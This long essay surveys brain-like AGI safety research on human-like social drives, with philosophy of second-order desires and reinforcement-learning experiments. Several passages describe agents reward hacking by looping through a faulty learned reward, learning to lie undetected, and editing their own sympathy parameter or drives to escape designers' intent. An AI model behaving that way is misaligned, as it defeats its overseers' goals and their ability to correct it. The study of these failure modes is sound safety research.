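# Reasoning about one's own drives: what tests on simulated agents leave out

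## Why test human-like drives in simulated agents, and what do the tests leave out?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine with human-level ability across the board (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) that learns and decides by principles similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one, but a small group of researchers works on how to make such a machine safe in case somebody does. One of their ideas is to model its drives on ours. Humans have innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward or penalty such as hunger, pain or discomfort at another person's distress, and some of these help make people kind. Programmers who understood those drives well enough could write something similar into the machine. An obvious first step would be to put candidate drives into much simpler learning programs, run the programs in a simulated world and see whether they help one another.

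People can reason about their drives and manage them as well as follow them. A man on a diet can notice that he is hungry, decide that hunger is a poor guide this month, keep biscuits out of the house and ask his doctor for a drug that dulls appetite. A simple program in an artificial world does none of this. A brain-like AGI presumably could, so good behaviour in the simple program might be a poor predictor of how the AGI would behave.

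### Reward, learned value and planning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A piece of code, the reward function, computes the score from what has just happened. The agent begins by acting more or less at random and gradually does more of whatever has brought higher scores. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, to show how much the reward function affects what an agent learns. If the reward is +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, AlphaZero could, with enough training, become superhuman at Reversi. If the two signs were swapped, the same program would become superhuman at losing Reversi.

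In a board game the reward comes only at the end, so the agent also needs a way to judge during the game whether it is doing well. It learns to estimate how good a position or plan is, and this estimate is its learned value. Reward trains the learned value but is distinct from it, and the estimate can be wrong or out of date. Some agents also learn a model of the world, which predicts what would follow from an action. These agents can plan by running possible actions through the model and picking the one whose predicted outcome has the highest learned value.

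Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects brain-like AGI to be this kind of planning agent. Its source code would have a slot for the reward function, which the programmers could fill with anything they liked. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls this choice by far the most important place for them to intervene.

### A learning part and a steering part

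The proposal to fill that slot with something human rests on Byrnes's picture of the brain in *Two subsystems*, part of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026). He assigns more than nine tenths of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem, which starts life producing more or less random output and becomes useful through experience. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits are specified by genes. When the body is short of food, for instance, one such circuit produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turns down growth and fertility. The Steering Subsystem supplies the innate drives, and it is why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex end up good at such different things despite running roughly similar learning algorithms.

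A drive in this sense is cruder than a goal. "I want to get out of debt" is a goal, and the learning part of the brain had to construct it, because no circuit in the hypothalamus has a built-in concept of debt. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) defines reward as a signal inside the brain and an innate drive as the circuit that sends it. Eating cheese when hungry triggers the signal, but the cheese itself is not a reward. The paper defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before reward arrived and has therefore come to seem good in itself. The brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward.

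If this is right, a brain-like AGI will not be kind unless somebody builds in the sources of kindness. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, so general intelligence evidently does not require those instincts. He makes the same point about software in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). If the reward for MuZero, another game-learning program, is fixed at zero, it will make random moves forever and will not start pursuing justice.

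All this is one researcher's framework. Byrnes said in a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, that he had made up the two subsystem terms. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, praises his account as a remarkable synthesis, and he thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly probably agrees with him that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to strongly reject that claim because they think the cortex has specialised modules built in. Neuroscientists also dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, though they partly disagree about how broadly to use the term. Beren Millidge, whose 2023 essay Byrnes disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*, holds that empathy results from the way brains learn about reward and did not have to evolve for its social benefits.

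These disagreements affect what simulations can show. If Pinker's side is right, some of what makes people decent may come from inborn structure that a reward function cannot reproduce, and a test that varied only the reward function would miss it. If Millidge is right, researchers might credit a social drive with behaviour that would have appeared without it.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

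Byrnes aims to work out how human social drives operate, edit them, and install the edited version. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he guesses that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem issues reward or penalty according to what another person seems to be feeling. The response also depends on whether we see that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about us at that moment.

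Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for the pleasure people feel at a friend's pleasure, and the displeasure they feel at a friend's distress, when the friend's feelings have nothing to do with them. For example, a woman feels awful when she hears that an old friend is in hospital in another city, and feels better a week later when she hears that the friend is home, though nothing has happened to her either time.

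The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend's feeling is directed at oneself. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of bringing good news to someone named Zoe. Zoe is delighted while looking at the person who brought the news, and that person finds this immediately pleasurable, regardless of any credit it may earn later. Many such moments produce the wish to help, the wish to be admired, and a good deal of norm-following. They also produce sugar-coating, blame-dodging and flattery, which win approval just as well.

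With enemies, the circuit's rewards reverse sign, so it rewards gloating and picking fights. Byrnes would leave those two drives out of an AGI, perhaps with some exceptions during training.

In the hospital example, the woman saw nothing, and a belief was enough to set off the penalty. Most reinforcement-learning software lacks this feature. Byrnes explains the mechanism with spiders. If only the sight of a spider brought a penalty, closing one's eyes would end it, and a learning brain would soon conclude that unseen spiders are harmless. He proposes that the brain's reward function itself contains learned predictors, which extend the reaction from a spider in view to one a person only believes is near. A programmer who wants to test something like human sympathy therefore has to decide whether the drive responds only to what the agent observes or also to what it believes.

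The circuit is not well established, as Byrnes acknowledges. He becomes less confident as the 2024 account moves from general principles to particular social instincts, and he calls its description of those instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the neurons that would register someone as a friend or enemy.

He is also unsure what the drives would do in a machine. Sympathy Reward by itself looks dangerous to him, because a very powerful agent that wanted only to see people feel good might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should push against this, because it leads to pride in being the sort of person who respects other people's preferences and follows shared norms. But he writes in the *Notes* that the effects of Approval Reward are harder to reason about than those of Sympathy Reward, and that the two together are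 harder still. He also doesn't know how strong Sympathy Reward should be. It would overwhelm every other motive at an enormous setting and do nothing at a tiny one, so he supposes that some useful range lies in between.

### What a simulation is for

Simulations suit questions like these. Researchers can build a small artificial world, give its agents both drives, vary the strength of each, and count how often the agents help. The experiment is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and a bad result does no harm.

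That last advantage may not be available later. Byrnes writes in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that developers of reinforcement-learning agents generally try a reward function, see the agent misbehave, switch it off, change something and try again. He expects this loop to start failing in catastrophically dangerous ways at some level of capability. If he is right, developers need to make as many of their mistakes as possible on weak agents. His plans for 2026 included working out which parts of a design one could test in advance, and how. The *Notes*, written later, still list test protocols as missing.

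An agent's helping results from its reward function together with its learning, planning and surroundings. A far more capable agent may have the same reward function as the tested agent, but the other three are different. People would like to infer that the drives that produced helping in the tests will also produce it in the more capable agent. This follows only if nothing the capable agent has in addition changes how its drives affect its behavior.

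A case from *We need a field of Reward Function Design* shows how that premise can fail. Penalising an agent for lying sounds like a good idea and penalising it for getting caught lying sounds like a bad one, but in practice they are the same rule, because only detected lies can be penalised. If the rule is tested on a clumsy agent whose lies are nearly always detected, the agent learns to tell the truth and the drive passes the test, but a skilled liar under the same rule learns to lie well.

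In that story, the skilled agent only has to be better at predicting other people, not to think about its own motives. A tester could look for the problem by making the simulated agents better at deception. The capable agent would also differ from the tested one in power, speed of thought and upbringing. Byrnes's biggest worry about the whole approach is that human social drives may work as hoped only at human speed, in a human society where nobody is too powerful.

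### The agent that can think about its drives

The remaining gap is that the capable agent can think about its own drives, which the tested agent could not do.

Imagine a simulated agent with a sympathy drive that affects what it learns and which actions it chooses. Its model of the world may cover food, walls and other agents, but it doesn't include the drive, so the agent can't make plans about the drive. A nurse who knows that she goes home miserable after every shift on a certain ward, by contrast, has a belief about how her own sympathy works. She can use that belief to ask for a transfer, teach herself to keep patients at a distance, or decide that being the kind of nurse she wants to be is worth the misery. Even if her sympathy is only as strong as the agent's, it may lead her to act differently.

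The omission matters more for Approval Reward, because in Byrnes's account much of this drive's effect on people comes through self-reflection. He imagines having an urge to read in bed and an urge to go for a walk alone. If his friends admired the outdoors and found reading embarrassing, he would come to think of the walk as what he really wants and the book as an addiction. With bookish friends, he would think the reverse. This sorting also predicts what he will apply willpower to, what he wants to want, and which urges he would remove if he could. An agent with no model of itself can have a reward for other agents' approval, but that reward can't lead it to sort its urges this way or form desires about them. A simulation of such agents could therefore miss a way that self-reflection undermines social drives, or a way that it stabilizes them.

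Thinking about a drive could change what an agent does in three ways. One is drive suppression, in which the drive stays the same but the agent deliberately keeps it from being triggered or from governing its actions. Sympathy Reward gives an agent an incentive to do this, because it makes the sight of suffering unpleasant, and the agent can end that feeling by helping or by looking away. People often look away without quite admitting it to themselves. An agent that understood exactly what triggered the feeling could arrange never to encounter the trigger.

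The tests also leave out self-modification, in which the agent changes its own drives, reward function, learned values or learning process. People can do this only crudely, with drugs or therapy for example, whereas a software agent might edit its code or build a successor without the drive. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Byrnes grants that an AGI could eventually undo its designers' choices in this way. But he thinks that his plans, if they work at all, would be reflectively stable, meaning that an agent with such motives would choose on reflection to keep them. He adds that he did not think about it too carefully, so this is a hunch rather than an argument, and the whole approach could fail if it is wrong.

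The remaining route is value reflection, in which the agent reconsiders what it ultimately cares about, perhaps without changing any drive. Byrnes thinks that rigorous armchair philosophy alone could severely shift an AGI's concepts, and he sees a dilemma in preparing for this. If the designers lock in certain values, such as the badness of torture, they prevent moral growth and make the AGI brittle. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want once its understanding of the world changes. A simulated agent that never questions its values can run for a million steps without meeting this problem, so its stability doesn't show what a more thoughtful agent would end up valuing.

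## What does reasoning about one's own drives consist of?

Reflecting on a drive takes several abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others. A woman who has smoked for ten years and wants to quit has them all, so her case shows how they differ.

The smoker has a drive. Strictly, it is a learned craving that rests on innate reward circuitry, but it motivates her much as hunger does. She also represents the craving, meaning she believes that she wants a cigarette. A person can have the craving without the belief. For example, a smoker on a long flight may snap at her husband because of the craving but blame the narrow seat.

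The woman also judges that her craving is bad, whereas a contented smoker knows just as well that she craves cigarettes and sees nothing wrong with it. The woman can also predict what the craving will do. She expects it to be worst on Friday evening, in the pub, after the second drink. Somebody else might condemn her own craving every Monday and still go to the pub every Friday expecting no trouble. Lastly, the woman has some means of changing the craving's effect. She can suggest the cinema instead of the pub, wear a nicotine patch, or try to keep her mind on something else. Without any such means, she would still smoke on Friday, even though she had predicted it.

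Being good at managing a drive doesn't show that someone disapproves of it. A contented smoker who knows what she will be like after two days in a mountain hut with no shop packs an extra carton. She represents her craving, predicts it and plans around it in order to satisfy it. Watching her pack would show that she understands her craving, but not whether she minds it.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Philosophers have written mostly about judging one's drives. The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. People usually have several first-order desires at once, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves them to act their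 "will".

Some second-order desires are desires to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of his own reach before the craving arrives. The woman who wants to quit smoking has something stronger, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because she wants her desire to stay off cigarettes to determine what she does.

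Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls the third addict a wanton. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has no preference about which desire prevails. Because he has not taken a side, as the unwilling addict has, he can neither win nor lose the struggle between them.

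A wanton can deliberate about how to get what he wants and put off one desire for the sake of another, but he does not care which desires he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons and holds that no wanton is a person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since an adult without second-order volitions would still seem to be a person. Personhood matters less here than the difference between reasoning about one's desires and caring which of them one acts on. A wanton, as defined, could know about his cravings, predict them and plan for them. The unwilling addict does care which desire he acts on, but he cannot make himself act on the one he prefers.

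Frankfurt also requires little of the judgement. He writes that second-order volitions are preferences, which a person may form capriciously and on no moral grounds. The woman may want to quit smoking because it is bad for her children or for her teeth.

### Why should the higher desire count for more?

A second-order volition is itself only a desire, as Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975). Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without showing that any of them represents the person better than the rest. Someone could care as little about which of her second-order volitions wins as the wanton cares about which of his cravings does. Appealing to a third-order or higher desire would raise the same difficulty.

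Frankfurt anticipated this regress. In the 1971 paper he held that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises about what she wants to want. Watson found this arbitrary, because it amounts to declaring that the regress ends. The philosopher Adrian Piper objects more bluntly that a person cannot simply decide whether a question remains open, and that being tired of asking gives no authority to the desire at which she happens to stop.

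Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face even though he sees nothing good in it at all. Watson would also dispute the order of events in Frankfurt's story. People usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than by inspecting their desires and choosing among them. On this view the woman first judges that a life without cigarettes is better, and her wish not to act on the craving follows from that judgement.

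A formula from decision theory helps to show what he is claiming. To score an action *a*, take each state of affairs *s* that might result, multiply its value by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

D(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*)

Watson reads the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume as holding that reason estimates the probabilities P and does the arithmetic, but plays no part in setting the values V. Plato held that reason also sets the values, and that to think something good is already to want it. Watson partly agrees with Plato. He thinks that people have sources of motivation independent of their appetites, and that a person is unfree when her appetites move her against what she values.

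Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's replies to the regress objection through two later essays. In *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), Frankfurt compared committing oneself to a desire with checking a sum. A careful person adds up the column again, gets the same figure, and stops. She could keep checking forever, but her results agree and she has no reason to expect a conflict, so stopping is not arbitrary. By 1992 he thought this still left the regress open, and he turned to what he called satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which the person has no tendency to change how things stand. This improves on the first version because satisfaction is not another desire, so it needs no further desire to approve it.

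Peeters objects that satisfaction fits poorly with Frankfurt's picture of a person as someone who actively takes charge of her motives. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks the analysis fails because it still depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires. And a smoker who has failed to quit eleven times and no longer has the energy to try might count as satisfied, which is an odd thing to call her. Frankfurt seems to have accepted something close to this in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), where he allows that people can make a desire their own "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. Further notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his later view as holding that identifying with a desire means accepting it, which a person can do without endorsing it. The exhausted smoker may well have stopped fighting her craving while still thinking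 it a bad one.

Where a person's judgements come from also matters. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson points out that the citizens in the novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He adds in a footnote that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's. It would also affect any designed mind. If programmers chose an AGI's drives, its approval of those drives might be partly their doing, and would then be poor evidence that they had chosen well.

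### Byrnes's mechanism

Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what makes a desire a person's own. A separate problem is how the woman's wish to quit could ever win if the craving is stronger. Byrnes proposes an answer in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, which he last revised in July 2026.

The proposal starts with the brain giving each thought a learned value, which Byrnes calls valence. The brain keeps a thought with a positive value and drops one with a negative value, so that another can take its place. If the idea of driving to the beach comes to mind and has a positive value, it stays, and planning begins as further thoughts arrive about how to get there. If one of those is the thought of sitting in traffic, and it has a strongly negative value, the brain drops the plan.

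Some thoughts are about the thinker. "Now solve for *x*" is about algebra, while "here I am at my desk, solving for *x*" is about oneself doing algebra. Byrnes writes G for the thought of a goal and S(G) for the corresponding thought about oneself. The two can have different values because they call different things to mind.

For eating sweets, G might be the toffee in the desk drawer and how it will taste, and its value is positive. S(G) is more like "me, eating sweets again". That thought may bring up the dentist and a promise made in January, and these associations may make its value negative. Byrnes says people describe this combination of a positive G and a negative S(G) as having an urge. When S(G) is attractive too, they say that they want the thing. In his view, there are only patterns in how the brain values thoughts, with no inner self behind the wanting that decides which thoughts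 to keep, and the self is part of how the brain represents one of those patterns.

Since G and S(G) both have a value, both can prompt planning, and someone lying in bed can plan in turn to get up and to stay there. But Byrnes thinks S(G) has the advantage in elaborate planning, because elaborate plans usually have to take account of the planner's own mind, and this brings S(G) to mind. If the woman wants a cigarette, she might think of driving to her friend Jo's house, where the smell of smoke will weaken her resolve. She can't consider this plan without thinking about her resolve, and so about herself as someone who is trying to quit. That thought is S(G), and because it is unpleasant, the plan now looks bad and she may stop thinking about it. She might still get a cigarette through a plan too quick for any such thought to interrupt, and Byrnes describes one with three steps. Her planning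 to quit meets no such obstacle, so she can bargain with herself, avoid certain friends, and prepare for the moods in which she knows she is weak.

This simple account explains a good deal, but one kind of case is hard to reconcile with it. Some drinkers cunningly hide bottles around the house for years, using a close knowledge of their own habits, and say they loathe themselves for it. Byrnes allows exceptions only for relatively fast and simple plans, which these are not. He could answer that S(G) must have been attractive while the drinker was planning, whatever the drinker felt about it afterwards. That may be true, but no case could count against his account unless someone can measure the value of S(G) separately from the planning it is supposed to explain.

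### Willpower

Byrnes explains willpower in the same terms. Someone who wants to get up but is lying on a very comfortable pillow can focus so firmly on the thought of herself getting up that she never thinks about the pillow. If she keeps doing this, she will get up. The method works for almost any goal, so we need to explain why people ever fail.

His answer is a further innate drive, which makes deliberate control of attention unpleasant in proportion to its strength. Call the appeal of the thought A, the strength of attention *e*, and the unpleasantness of each unit of attention *k*. The brain keeps the thought only while A – *k e* is above zero. But *e* also has to reach some minimum, *e*₀, or the pillow will break through. So willpower succeeds only if

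A > *k e*₀

A softer pillow raises *e*₀. Moods change *k*, so the same person can get up easily one morning and not the next.

Byrnes offers this drive as a hypothesis. He argues that stray thoughts are sometimes useful, so natural selection would have favored a drive against blocking them. He rejects the more familiar idea that concentration burns up energy, because the whole brain runs on about 20 watts, compared with roughly 800 for a person running. In principle, neuroscientists could look for a signal that tracks the effort of attention and lowers the value of the current thought, but he doesn't think anyone has done the experiment yet.

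### Is it reason that does the judging?

Byrnes thinks that both sides of the woman's struggle come from innate drives, and that it is a mistake to describe it as reason against appetite. He holds that the desire for justice or integrity feels right because of neurons in the hypothalamus that are probably a centimetre or two from the ones behind hunger and that affect motivation in a fundamentally similar way.

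Byrnes argues for this with the case of a hunger striker, who wants to eat and also wants freedom. One can ask why she cares about freedom and not, say, about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes, and then ask why she cares about whatever she gives as the answer. The questions end only at something that just feels good or bad to her, and in his view such a feeling has to come from an innate drive. He suggests that the better plans serve her desire for freedom because thinking about oneself tends to bring up how one looks to other people, which engages social drives such as pride.

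If he is right, learning to reflect lets an agent apply the values it has already learned to its own drives, but does not give it a new source of values. Two agents that reflected equally well but had different drives could approve of quite different things. An agent whose thoughts about itself had no particular value, good or bad, would understand its drives but, like a wanton, have no opinion of them.

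However, we can predict little about a judgement just from knowing that it derives from innate drives. The woman's view of smoking grew out of her drives through decades of learning, and it may now conflict with any of them, including her wish for approval if all her friends smoke. Someone with a complete list of her drives still could not predict whether she will try to quit.

Watson would also ask whether a negative S(G) is a judgement. He describes people who grew up believing that divorce is wicked and still recoil from it, though they now see no reason to stay married. He thinks their reaction is no more a judgement of value than hunger is. A smoker might likewise wince at the thought of herself smoking, yet conclude after calm thought that there is nothing wrong with it. Byrnes can describe her conclusion as another thought with its own value, but his account gives no obvious reason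 to treat the conclusion as her real opinion and the wince as a leftover from her upbringing.

Other philosophers give reason much more authority than this. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that there are rational requirements on action just as there are on thought, and that ethics is among them. Someone who ignored the claims of morality would then be making a mistake in reasoning, whatever drives she had. Frankfurt rejects this, pointing out that we don't respond to wicked people as we respond to people who are bad at logic. He also argues that reason alone can't show that anything is important. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so one must already know what is important before one can begin to reason about it. For Frankfurt, that reasoning has to start from what a person actually cares about, and above all what she loves, which is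 not under her control.

The first of these arguments is weak, since Nagel could reply that some errors of reasoning hurt other people and that we resent those errors. The second is better. Like Byrnes's questions to the hunger striker, it shows that giving reasons has to stop somewhere, but not that it has to stop at a feeling. A rationalist can say that it stops at something any thinker can see to be true, as it does in logic.

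Even if Nagel's claim is true, though, it is not enough to predict what a machine would do. A rationalist can say that Byrnes's high-functioning sociopaths fail to do what reason requires, and an AGI without social drives might fail in the same way. Anyone who expects such an AGI to become decent by thinking hard enough has to accept something closer to Plato's view, that seeing what is good makes an agent want it.

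## Which of these abilities do the simulated agents have?

The smoker who wants to quit has a craving, knows that she has it, thinks it is bad, can predict how it will affect her, and has some way to change that effect. Every simulation of a drive gives its agent something that works like the craving, but the other four abilities are much rarer.

In 2022 three volunteers in Hamburg started aintelope, a project to test Byrnes's idea directly by giving simulated agents human-like instincts and seeing how they behaved. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources, and wrote a toy world with a simple reinforcement-learning agent in it. They hoped to show that a small set of instincts could produce complex behaviour, shorten training, and make agents help one another. Ideally, the agents would behave as if they had values like altruism or honesty.

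The group's status report on 2023 and early 2024, *aintelope project update*, lists hackathons, a grant and work on agents with several instincts at once, but no experimental results. Roland Pihlakas, who joined the project in 2023, has published a set of test worlds. In these worlds, described in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), the agent has to eat and drink neither too little nor too much, and it can earn a cooperation score by letting another agent reach the food. The agent observes signals from its own body, so it can tell when its stomach is empty. But the environment calculates the penalty for an empty stomach, and the agent receives only the result and can't observe the rule behind it.

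Researchers with other aims have reported more.

### Praise that outlasts the caregiver

Children often behave as their parents taught them even when no parent is watching. This is puzzling if they learn by reinforcement, because a learner normally stops doing something that no longer earns a reward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested a possible explanation, that the learner builds a model of the parent's praise and uses it as a reward when the parent is gone.

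The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles in random places. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The agent learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. If the caregiver stays, the agent's performance ends up close to the best possible. When the researchers removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, performance fell rapidly to zero. Moving forward still carried a penalty but no longer brought any reward, so the agent did better by staying where it was.

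They then gave the agent a second neural network, which learned from a record of the caregiver's rewards. Given a situation and an action, it predicts what the caregiver would have paid. The agent's total reward is

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 – P) × R_i

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is there and 0 otherwise, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. With this addition, the agent reached the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

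The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar grids. The researchers socialised agents in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five, where they learned for another 6,000 episodes from the internal reward alone. These agents did better than copies that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards (p = 0.32), though ten runs of each may have been too few to detect a modest difference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model may carry over to new places more easily than a habit does, because it only has to recognise a good step, not work out a whole route.

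The method depends on how well the network has learned. Each doubling of the training data cut the network's error by about a factor of ten. When the network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. It had learned to travel in loops that the faulty network scored highly. This is reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

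In the final experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, agents with the internal network kept clearing the path in new grids, while agents without it stopped.

This simulated social drive survives the loss of its source, and the agent contains a network that models its own reward. But the network only supplies the numbers that the agent learns from. The part of the agent that picks actions observes the grid, but it cannot observe that the agent has this network. A woman who kept walking in circles because it felt good might notice that she was getting nowhere and start to distrust the feeling. The looping agent could not do this, because the faulty network was the only guide to the caregiver's wishes that still affected its learning.

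Rong and Kleiman-Weiner say a learner should leave its caregiver when the drawbacks of one more piece of feedback would outweigh its benefits. Someone has to judge how good the internal reward has become, and they think the learner can estimate that only weakly. They leave the estimate to cultural evolution, which can average over many learners.

### Another agent's hunger as one's own

The caregiver in that experiment gave something up to help. Two other simulations come closer to Sympathy Reward, because in them the agent's own drive responds to another agent's need.

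Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave their agents a drive to keep their energy at a healthy level. The drive D measures how far an agent's energy is from that level, and reward is proportional to the fall in D. In the simplest world, which they based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent has food and the other has none. At each step, the agent with food can eat or pass food to its partner.

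Some agents could see how much energy the partner had. In others the researchers added the partner's need to the agent's own drive at half weight:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Only agents with the second arrangement learned to share. Agents that only saw the partner's hunger let the partner starve. Agents with both arrangements shared most precisely, passing food when the partner was low on energy.

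In a further experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy instead of reading it directly. Each agent had an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression. In a small corridor world, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only perceived the partner's state, compared with 2,147 with the shared drive and as many as 2,812 with both. So this drive responds to a belief about another agent, as Byrnes thinks human sympathy does. Part of the effect is unexplained, because even an untrained decoder kept pairs alive for well over a thousand steps when the drives were linked.

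The decoder also gives the agent a little self-knowledge, because the agent learns which expression goes with which level of energy. The smoker's equivalent would be learning to read the nicotine level in her blood, which is useful but would not tell her that she craves cigarettes. Similarly, the agent never learns that low energy makes it seek food, or that its partner's hunger counts for half as much as its own.

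Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller agent that plans. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the strength of the sympathy. The agent uses a model to predict the outcome of each possible plan, and chooses by how much distress it would have afterwards. The partner's welfare affects the choice only through this distress.

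In a one-step test, the agent starts with 0.55 units of energy and a piece of food, and its partner starts with 0.20. With λ at zero, the agent eats the food, and the two finish with 0.79 and 0.19. With λ at 0.95, it passes the food to its partner, and they finish with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent starts passing the food when λ reaches about 0.91. In a longer test, the agent with sympathy fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it to its partner at the other. It stopped helping when Sanyal turned off the coupling or fed the coupling a false reading of the partner's energy. In harsher versions of the corridor, the agent failed to rescue its partner at every value of λ that Sanyal tried. Sanyal wrote the controller by hand and nothing in these worlds is random, so the results follow from the design and don't show what agents tend to learn.

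Of these agents, Sanyal's comes closest to predicting its own drive. Its planning model includes the equations for its distress, and it calculates how distressed it will be if it eats and if it helps. The smoker, however, predicts that on Friday the craving may make her do what she now hopes not to do. Sanyal's agent never has to plan around its own future weakness, because it chooses a whole sequence of actions at once and assumes that it will carry them out.

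The agent also cannot change the drive. It can move left or right, pick food up, eat, pass or wait, and none of these actions affects λ. Suppose it could also set λ to zero. If its own shortfall were 0.2 and its partner's 0.5, then with λ at 0.95 its distress would be 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675. Setting λ to zero would immediately cut this to 0.2, and the agent could then eat the food. An agent that scored plans only by its own predicted distress would probably do this. The extra action would then reverse the result of the experiment, even though the agent began with the same drive and used the same planner.

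The reversal depends on letting the agent score the future as if its sympathy were already gone. If it scored the future by its present concern for its partner, it would treat turning off λ as a way of letting the partner starve. Theorems on self-modification depend largely on which of these two ways of scoring the agent uses.

### Whisky and Gold

An older test did include an action that changes the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds for testing the safety of learning agents. In one of them, Whisky and Gold, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a gold coin, which is worth 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses one point with each step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but an agent that drinks it makes 90 per cent of its later moves at random, so the agent does best to walk around the flask. It can observe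 whether it has drunk the whisky.

The researchers compared two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that was then new. They differ in how they estimate the value Q of an action *a* in a situation *s*. After each step, the Q-learning version moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where r is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less. The maximum is over all possible next actions *a*′, so the estimate assumes that the agent will act as well as it can from then on. The other version uses a rule called Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

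If the gold is six steps away and we ignore γ, walking there sober earns 50 – 6 = 44 points. Q-learning values drinking on the way at 50 + 5 – 6 = 49, because it assumes that the drunken agent will walk straight to the gold. If the agent instead wanders for 30 steps, it gets 50 + 5 – 30 = 25. Sarsa's estimate is much lower than Q-learning's because it learns from the wandering. In the experiment, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky and scored worse, while the Sarsa agent learned to avoid it. The researchers left out a third algorithm, A2C, because the whisky changes the set proportion of random moves an agent makes, and A2C does not explore that way.

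The Sarsa agent's success required very little insight. Leike and colleagues mention that the Q-learning version also quickly learns to avoid the whisky if it adds up rewards from three steps before updating, a standard feature of Rainbow that they had switched off. Sarsa also learned to avoid the whisky by drinking it repeatedly. A person who has never tried heroin can decide never to try it, and if the first dose changed what she wanted, she might not get the chance to learn from a second.

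The difference depends on whether an algorithm's estimates take account of interference with the agent's actions. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to Sarsa being on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the way the agent currently behaves, while Q-learning evaluates the best way it could behave. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not explain the difference. They wrote two on-policy versions of Sarsa, one that updates from the action the agent selected and one that updates from the action that happened. In a smaller Whisky and Gold world, the first drank the whisky, as Q-learning did, and the second did not. An evolutionary method, which tries out many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, also avoided the whisky.

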